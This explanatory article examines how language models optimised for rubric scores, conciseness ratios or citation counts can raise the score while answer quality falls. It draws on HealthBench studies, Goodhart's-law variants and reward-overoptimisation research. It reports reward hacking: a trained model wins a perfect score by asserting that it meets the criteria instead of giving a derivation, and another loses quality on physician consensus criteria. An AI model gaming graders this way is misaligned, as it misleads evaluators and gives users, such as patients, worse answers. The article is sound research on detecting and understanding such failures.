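# How Rubric Scores, Conciseness Ratios and Citation Percentages Are Gamed When Language Models Are Optimised for Them

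## What a rubric score measures and what counts as gaming it

Many of the questions people ask large language models have no single right answer, such as what to do about a sore neck, how to derive a physical law, or what the research on a topic has found. Nobody can mark these answers against a key, so researchers and developers grade them with proxies for quality. A common proxy is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model checks the answer against. Others count the words per fact, penalise extra length, or measure the percentage of claims that carry a citation. These scores can be fair guides to quality while nobody is trying to raise them. Once developers train a model on a score, or adjust a product to raise it, the score can go up while the answers get worse. This is usually called gaming or reward hacking.

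*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from physics in which two differently trained models had to derive a probability distribution for particles that must keep a minimum distance from one another. One model wrote out the formulas and stated which arrangements of particles the constraint rules out. Its answer scored 0.648 out of 1. The other model wrote sentences about a derivation, saying that the distribution "is derived", that each section is clearly labelled, that the answer is at least 7,000 words long and that it meets the rubric criteria. That answer scored 1.000, although it would have been of little use to a student who needed the derivation.

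The target is the quality one cares about, here a correct and usable derivation, which nobody can score directly. The proxy is the measurable stand-in, here the rubric score. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone selects or trains answers to score well on the proxy. Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the target, or while lowering it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" in nearly the same sense, for a model that gains reward while moving away from the intended quality, and neither definition mentions intent.

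The idea is much older than language models. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known version is a paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in a 1997 paper on audits of British universities: once people turn a measure into a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". (Her "target" corresponds to the proxy.) The social scientist Donald Campbell had argued as early as 1969 that the more weight social decisions give to a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures that corrupt it. Goodhart's version fits language models better than Campbell's because a regularity can collapse without anyone wanting it to, whereas Campbell's brings to mind people with something to gain. The collapse can happen through several distinct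 mechanisms.

### From checklist to number

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of criteria that covers several dimensions of quality. In practice it is usually a flat list written for one prompt. Each criterion is a sentence with a number of points attached, positive for something a good answer should do and negative for a fault. A language model acting as judge reads the conversation and the answer, and returns yes or no for every criterion. For a criterion with negative points, "yes" means that the fault is present. The score is then

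$$R = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no. Dividing by the sum of the positive points puts rubrics of different sizes on one scale. An answer that does everything on the list and commits none of the listed faults scores 1.

Wang and colleagues reproduce a prompt from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The person is fairly sure it isn't an emergency and wants to fix their posture. Under three of the criteria, an answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, earns 6 points for advice to text less and call more, and loses 5 points for not recommending professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. With only these three criteria, the denominator is 15 (9 + 6).

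| What the answer contains | +9 | +6 | −5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture advice, texting tip, when to seek help | yes | yes | no | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Posture advice, texting tip | yes | yes | yes | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Posture advice, when to seek help | yes | no | no | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Texting tip | no | yes | yes | 1/15 = 0.07 |

In the two middle rows of the table, an answer that leaves out when to see a doctor outscores one that includes it, because a tip about phone calls earns more points than the omission loses. That order is wrong for a reader whose fingers have started to tingle, even though all the judge's verdicts in the table are correct. In the physics case, the judge wrongly gave credit for a derivation that was not there. A score can therefore differ from the target because of what the rubric lists and how it adds up the points, or because the verdicts are wrong. Mahmoud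 and colleagues measure these two problems separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues vary the formula by also awarding points for each fault that an answer avoids, and dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all points. This shifts and rescales the scores but does not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Another variant raises negative scores to zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. The answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for never telling the user to call for emergency help, out of 25 positive points. Its raw score of −0.12 becomes 0 under this variant, so a further dangerous omission would not lower the score.

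### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric gaming comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. The users in these conversations include patients, relatives and clinicians. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the overall score is the average over conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Another 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Researchers also report results on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations on which leading models did badly.

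Physicians write the criteria, but a model grades answers against them. The standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which grades one criterion per request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same procedure to grade Google's AI search summaries on 41,180 criteria, a number that would be impractical for physicians to grade by hand. To check the judge, HealthBench includes 60,896 grades that physicians gave on the consensus criteria. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 scores 0.71 and the average physician 0.65, according to figures collected in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The judge therefore agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree with each other, although their own agreement is not very high. The check provides little evidence of how well the judge grades answers from models trained to score well with it.

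A high score on such a rubric mostly means that the answer covers many of the listed points. Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case and asked hospital physicians to write answers to 285 cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average, or 34%. Eleven leading language models met between 39.6% and 52.1%, but GPT-5.1 graded them, so the two results are only roughly comparable. The gap is more likely due to physicians writing shorter answers, which leave out much of what a rubric counts, than to the models giving better medical advice.

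A rubric score can also miss a part of quality altogether. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, have practically the same HealthBench score, 19.94% and 19.80%. One learned from unscreened medical conversations and the other from examples chosen for safety. On a separate test of risks to patients, the first gave safe answers 38% of the time and the second 75%. Nobody had gamed anything there. But a developer watching only HealthBench would have had no reason to prefer the safer model. (OpenAI has since put a price on length in its HealthBench reporting, which deals with a different weakness.)

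### Why rubrics became rewards

Rubrics were first used to evaluate models. They became training signals because reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for what works, was hard to extend beyond fields like mathematics and programming. It had done very well there because a program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against tests, but medical advice has no such key. The usual substitute was a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. That takes many comparisons, and such models tend to pick up on superficial features like length and formatting.

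Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed breaking quality into items that a judge can check and using the weighted sum as the reward. An answer key is then a rubric with one criterion. They had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers for about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with these rubrics. Compared with training on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, the best version improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by 7%.

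The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the 31% gain on HealthBench but more trustworthy. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% could be skill at satisfying that particular judge. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, which makes the gain there harder to attribute to the judge. Rubric training can clearly teach a model something. Its use has also spread well beyond research. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data.

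### How the pressure is applied

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to optimise a model for a rubric score. Most of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used groups of 8 answers, with 64 prompts per training step and 300 steps, for a total of 153,600 scored answers in one run. At that volume, developers tend to use a cheap training judge and keep a stronger reference judge to check the result.

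Suppose the four answers about the sore neck formed such a group. Their average score is 0.583. The answer with the texting tip but no advice on seeking help scores 0.083 above average, and the answer with that advice but no texting tip scores 0.017 above. Training makes both more likely, but it pushes five times as strongly towards the first, which is the worse answer. The algorithm also receives only one score for the whole answer, so it cannot credit individual sentences for the points they earned. If a high-scoring answer includes a boast about meeting the criteria, the boast becomes more likely along with everything else. The model that wrote the empty derivation had been trained this way for 600 steps.

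Best-of-n selection applies optimisation pressure without changing the model's weights. It samples n answers to the same prompt, has the judge score them and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 6, that answer falls on average around the 86th percentile of the model's own answers to the prompt, and doubling n to 12 raises this only to the 92nd, so the pressure is fairly mild. The selected answers can go straight to users or serve as training examples for another model.

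*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies both kinds of pressure to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One copy was fine-tuned on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and another was trained with GRPO on medical rubrics. On HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, the original model scored 26.1, the fine-tuned copy 35.1 and the GRPO copy 31.9. On the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not part of the reward, the original scored 54.1, and the fine-tuned copy rose to 66.3 while the GRPO copy fell to 26.0. Only the GRPO copy's result looks like gaming, and it can't be detected from the conversation-specific score, which both methods were meant to raise and did. I would not conclude from this that one method is generally better, since the ready-made answers came from outside the model and may simply have been good.

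Pressure can also come from developers who never train a model. They reword the instructions that a product sends to its model, or change how it searches for sources, then run the benchmark again and keep the change if the score goes up. This is best-of-n selection applied to versions of the product instead of answers. Synduct, the company behind *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reports 0.68 on HealthBench Hard for its clinical assistant, against 0.46 for GPT-5, and describes the evaluation as a guide to further development. There is no sign that the company gamed the benchmark, and finding weaknesses is a proper use of an evaluation. Still, developing a product this way selects for whatever raises the score. If a developer adds an instruction to end every health answer with a few lifestyle tips, some of the tips will match criteria, the score will go up, and the instruction will stay. The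 model itself has not changed, and the developer may sincerely believe that the answers have improved.

Training data can also come from models given instructions of this kind. The model that wrote the empty derivation was first trained on answers from a larger model, which saw the rubric and was told to maximise the total score without mentioning the rubric. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those answers still claimed to meet the criteria, that the smaller model learned to do the same, and that reinforcement learning strengthened the habit because the judge accepted the claims as evidence.

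## Why optimisation separates a proxy from its target

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can separate a proxy from its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often operate together, but it helps to consider them separately because regressional effects alone only make a score too optimistic, while the other three can make further optimisation harmful.

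### Four mechanisms

Regressional effects come from noise. A score is quality plus some error, so picking the highest score means picking partly for the error. If two answers are equally good, the judge may credit one with an extra criterion because of how it happens to be worded, and the top answer out of hundreds has probably benefited from several such accidents. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic mechanism and unavoidable with any inexact measure.

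Extremal effects appear when optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which the proxy and the target moved together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the data from which a reward model learns, it will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words no longer help. The learned relationship may have been only a rough approximation, like a straight line fitted to the start of a curve, or the true relationship may change beyond some point. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change is sharp.

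Causal effects arise because a proxy that correlates with its target may stop doing so when someone changes the proxy directly. Suppose well-informed writers make fewer mistakes and cite more sources. The number of citations then predicts accuracy, and a developer who picks the answer with the most citations from a hundred existing ones may well get an accurate one. But if the developer tells the model to add citations, the count goes up without adding to the model's knowledge.

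Adversarial effects need a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The equivalent for text would be a contractor who is paid for every cited sentence and attaches a loosely related link to each one. It is debatable whether a language model in training counts as such a party, but this makes little difference to the quality of the answers, since reinforcement learning can arrive at the same loosely related links by trial and error.

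### The best of 1,000 answers

The regressional case can be worked out in full. Let $G$ be the quality of an answer, $X$ the judge's error and $M = G + X$ the score. Suppose $G$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

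The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. To find the quality behind it, Gao and colleagues use the formula

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

Quality and error both have a mean of zero, and they contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances, which are equal here. The highest-scoring answer therefore has an expected quality of 2.29, half its expected score. An answer of that quality is better than about 99 in 100 of the model's answers, but it falls short of the 3.24 that the developer would get by selecting on quality itself.

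More selection widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still improves. With a million samples, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the quality behind it to about 3.4. If this kind of noise were the only problem, a developer could optimise as hard as the budget allowed, and quality would just improve less than the score suggested. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because the developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. In the example, the discount corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which answer wins. It would do that only if the developer knew that some answers, perhaps the very long ones, get noisier scores than others.

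### Rare but very large errors

All this depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose a second judge scores every answer correctly, except that it gives one in 1,000, chosen at random, ten unearned points. The table gives the expected quality of the winning answer under each judge.

| Answers sampled | Selecting on quality itself | Judge with normal error | Judge with rare large errors |
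|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

The second judge is much better by the usual check, since its scores correlate with quality at 0.95, against 0.71 for the first. It also does better under mild selection. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one with unearned points, and such an answer ranks first almost regardless of its quality. A developer who compared the two judges on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably choose the second and discover the problem only under stronger selection.

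The slight recovery at 10,000 occurs because the bonus has a fixed size. Once the sample contains about ten answers with the bonus, the best of them scores highest. With heavy-tailed errors, quality may not recover, because larger samples keep producing larger errors. (A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when such errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selection eventually stops improving quality: as the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average of all answers. If the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the same procedure raises quality without limit.

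Developers who use reinforcement learning often try to contain such errors with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model write answer $y$. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty is no protection against heavy-tailed errors. Some model always exists with an average score as high as one likes, a divergence as close to zero as one likes, and answers no better than the original's. The trick is to write a grossly overpaid answer very rarely. If an answer gets 10,000 points, writing it once in 1,000 times adds 10 to the average score, and under a heavy tail the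 original model was not so unlikely to write something like it anyway.

The evidence so far suggests that real reward models don't have such errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would score too highly. If a language model wrote the best string they found in 1% of its outputs, it would move 13 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't exclude worse cases. The theorem itself doesn't apply to rubric scores because they cannot exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic form. But a bad answer can still get the maximum score, as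 the physics answer without a derivation did.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either, because the result that they are safe assumes that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly and makes normally distributed errors only on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because some of the errors raise their scores above those of excellent answers, and the quality of the selected answers tends to the average.

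### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The error is often systematic rather than random, because the proxy covers only part of what people care about. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem in the design of pay. A worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. This can explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even though they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. The explanation assumes that workers will do some useful work without a bonus.

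In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply the idea to machines that optimise a fixed objective. They assume that a person cares about several attributes of the world and that more of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising indefinitely. They also assume that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes but omits at least one, and that the machine raises the proxy as far as it can. Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine could convert any remaining amount into an included attribute and score higher.

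A small example shows how quality changes as a rubric score is optimised. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences, each of which either adds a new point or checks and qualifies an existing one. Let completeness $c$ be the number of sentences of the first kind, accuracy $a$ the number of the second, and quality $\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{a}$, so that the first few sentences of either kind help most. The rubric rewards only completeness.

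| Sentences that add points | Sentences that check them | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The score is a good guide up to five points because the answer started with too few. After that, each extra point takes away more in accuracy than it adds in completeness. A developer who tested the rubric only on short, sparse answers would conclude that it works. Quality stops falling at 3.16 here because accuracy cannot go below zero. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, as in the example.

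The most questionable assumption for language models is the fixed budget. A model that writes carelessly may have room to both add points and check them, in which case training on completeness need not reduce accuracy. The improvement that Gunjal and colleagues found on multiple-choice science questions after rubric training would be hard to explain if every gain on a rubric made something else worse. The trade-off probably appears later, when the model has used up the easy improvements or when a length limit means that adding one sentence requires cutting another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify cases where an incomplete proxy helps. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes untouched, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Small steps are also real gains if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the machine reduces the others only to increase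 those. The designer then has to revise the proxy as priorities change, which in the example would mean starting to reward accuracy at five points.

### What makes a proxy hackable

Given how easily a proxy leaves something out, one might look for a simplified proxy that is safe however hard anyone optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. A policy is a rule for behaving, such as a language model with particular weights, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

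$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy $J_1$ is unhackable with respect to a target $J_2$ if no change from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$. The three-criterion sore-neck rubric is hackable because an answer can gain points by replacing its advice on when to see a doctor with a tip about texting.

Some proxies leave out part of the target but still never score a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another that is worth more. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, although it is worth half as much. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave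 things out if their combined value is no greater than that of the least valuable thing it keeps.

But this works only for a robot that always does the same thing. For policies that involve chance, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.7 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. A model that writes the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both measures. Switching to a model that always writes the middle answer raises the proxy score to 0.7 but lowers the true value to 0.5. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the theorem applies to them, at least if we treat their possible answers as finite in number.

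The result rules out a rubric that is both simpler than the target and safe under every possible change to the model. It does not show that training on a simpler rubric will do harm, because the definition of hackability includes losses of any size and changes that no training run would make. As Skalse and colleagues put it, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also observe that one direction of disagreement matters much less in practice, since optimising the proxy would not find a policy that has a high true reward and a complicated way of getting a low proxy score.

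*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving definition. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and a policy that optimises the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's examples, average traffic speed is a proxy for short commutes, and typical human driving is the base policy. A trained controller hacks the reward if commutes end up longer than with human drivers. This definition is closer to what developers worry about. It would cover the GRPO-trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, if one takes the physicians' consensus criteria as the target. It would not cover a model that improved a little while its score improved a lot, which is still gaming in the broader sense.

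### Rise and fall in a controlled experiment

Experiments are needed to find how much a language model can be optimised against a learned proxy before quality falls, but for a long time nobody had done them carefully because they require so many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the target. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score as optimisation increased.

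They measured the pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from $n$ as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000, the most they tried, costs 10. With the gold score of the original model set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

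The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data. In both curves, $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The fitted curves return to zero, where all the improvement has been lost, at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so part of the agreement was predicted in advance.

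Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more data, gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

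Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in quality, since quality never declined in the 1,000-answer example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, as answers moved away from those the proxies had learned from. Kwa and colleagues, whose tests suggested light tails, offer a compatible explanation. They suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that people may tend to dislike the text that a reward model overrates.

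The gold model was a proxy for human judgment, so the experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the smaller models. The decline could therefore start earlier when the target is human judgment itself. All the models were also small and old by today's standards. Gao and colleagues thought them incapable of adversarial strategies and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models capable of them.

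The shape has turned up elsewhere, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences serve as the measure of quality. Correcting for length changed the curve without removing the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and arrives at a different law. Performance grows roughly as

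$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M_c,\; K\}}$$

where $M_c$ is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation cannot help without more data, and the logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the square root of the logarithm by only about a fifth. None of these laws carries over directly to rubrics, which people or models write instead of fitting them to comparisons, though rubric rewards can show a similar rise and fall.

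### Errors among the highest scores

Two proxies with the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which errors matter under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They assume that the quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy score is a function $f$ of quality that shuffles the order of the answers but leaves the scores evenly spread. The average quality after training is then

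$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\, du}$$

where $u$ is a proxy score, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the quality of the answers that get this score, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller $\lambda$ means more pressure. The divergence from the original model depends only on $\lambda$, so one can compare different proxies at exactly the same pressure.

The factor $e^{u/\lambda}$ makes a proxy's mistakes near the top matter much more than mistakes lower down. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, which moves the model about as far as choosing the best of nine answers, an answer at the very top counts about 150 times as much as one in the middle. A perfect proxy then raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.90, and a proxy that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers does practically as well. A proxy that reverses the order of the better half, so that the best answer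 gets the score of a middling one and vice versa, raises it only to 0.60. As the optimisation pressure increases further, average quality under this last proxy falls back towards 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy which correctly ranks only the top 10% of answers comes close to the best possible result at moderate pressure, even if it gets the rest wrong. With the top 40% in the right order, the result is nearly optimal across the board. They also have evidence that rubrics are weakest where this matters. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and compared the resulting scores with the same model's overall preferences between pairs of answers. The rubrics picked the preferred answer in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model and in 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not worse than guessing. But a tie between two good answers is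 also a failure to tell them apart, and rubrics produce many ties because good answers tend to meet the same criteria. (Zhang and colleagues use the result to refine rubrics, which is a matter of remedies.)

The model leaves out a common kind of error. It assumes that the score depends only on quality, so equally good answers always get the same score, whereas real judges can score one higher for padding or flattery. The lesson about errors at the top of the score range still holds, because the formula weights answers by their proxy score, not their quality. A worthless answer that gets a perfect score is therefore an error at the top.

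### When a proxy stays useful

In most of these models the target improves before it gets worse, and in some it never gets worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which form occurs. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and add a benign form, in which the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal keeps rising as far as it can.

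The 1,000-answer example shows the benign form. Score and quality correlate at 0.71 across all answers, but only at about 0.24 among those that score above 4.58, and the correlation tends to zero as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold would still improve average quality, even though a developer who looked only at the top answers might decide that the score had become worthless. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this improvement occurs for normally distributed goals and errors, even when the two are correlated, provided that quality varies more than the error does. A fading correlation among the best-scoring answers is therefore a reason to check them by other means, but it does not prove that optimisation has started to do damage.

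In their example of the strong form, errors are heavy-tailed and largest when quality is lowest. As the score rises, expected quality falls to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it falls only to the average. It also falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from independent errors. How the errors relate to quality can therefore matter as much as how large they get. For text, the equivalent would be a judge that overrates answers most when they contain the least, for instance because an answer with no derivation leaves more room for a false claim that it contains one.

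A developer cannot easily tell from ordinary answers which of these cases applies. The tail of the error and its relation to quality show up mainly in answers that the original model almost never writes, so a check on a few hundred typical answers will include few or none of them. But developers can look in advance at what raises the score on a particular measure, and ask what the easiest way to raise it would be.

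## Tokens per evidence point and other conciseness ratios

The easiest way to improve a conciseness ratio is to leave out whatever takes many words to explain, and important points often take more words than trivial ones. A conciseness ratio compares the length of an answer with the amount of content in it. The simplest is tokens per evidence point, where a token is a word or part of a word and an evidence point is one counted unit of support, such as a fact, a finding or a sourced claim. A lower number is better, but some measures invert the ratio and report content per token, so that higher is better. The aim is sensible, because language models often pad their answers, which adds tokens without adding points.

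### Why expensive points disappear

Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens and $N$ points, and the writer could add a point that costs $c$ tokens. The ratio improves if

$$\frac{T+c}{N+1} < \frac{T}{N} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < \frac{T}{N}$$

(Multiplying out the left side gives $NT + Nc < NT + T$, which simplifies to the right side.) A new point therefore improves the ratio only if it uses fewer tokens than the current average, however important the point is.

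For example, an answer to someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together might have a 40-token introduction and six points. Three short points, of 20, 25 and 30 tokens, cover what the medicines are for and a common side effect. The other three, of 60, 120 and 200 tokens, deal with the combination. The longest gives the level of kidney function at which the combination becomes dangerous. The full answer has 495 tokens and scores 82.5 tokens per point. The table shows the score if the writer keeps only the shortest points.

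| Points kept | Tokens, with introduction | Tokens per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 85 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 115 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 175 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 295 | 59.0 |
| 6 | 495 | 82.5 |

The best score goes to an answer that describes both medicines and never says whether they are safe together.

Without the 40-token introduction, the best answer would be the single 20-token point. With a 200-token introduction, the best answer would keep four points, because the 60-token point would then be shorter than the average number of tokens per point. The ratio therefore sets no fixed limit on how long a worthwhile point can be, unlike a penalty that deducts the same amount for every extra character. The limit also gets stricter as answers get shorter. A new 80-token point would improve the full answer's ratio but worsen the three-point answer's, so a model trained on the ratio would have less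 and less room for explanation as its score improved.

The same pattern appears in measurements of real systems. In *Not Worth Another Token*, Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues (2026) tried to make a research program cheaper to run by discarding retrieved material that seemed to add little. The program splits a question into smaller ones, searches the web and writes a report. One of the rules they tested scored each passage by how much its meaning differed from everything already kept. Over 100 questions, this rule cut the program's average token use from 375,400 to 175,700. The average quality score from a judge with a rubric barely changed, falling from 57.8 to 57.0. But a separate score for covering the key points of the source documents, which also penalises contradictions, fell from 70.2 to 42.9.

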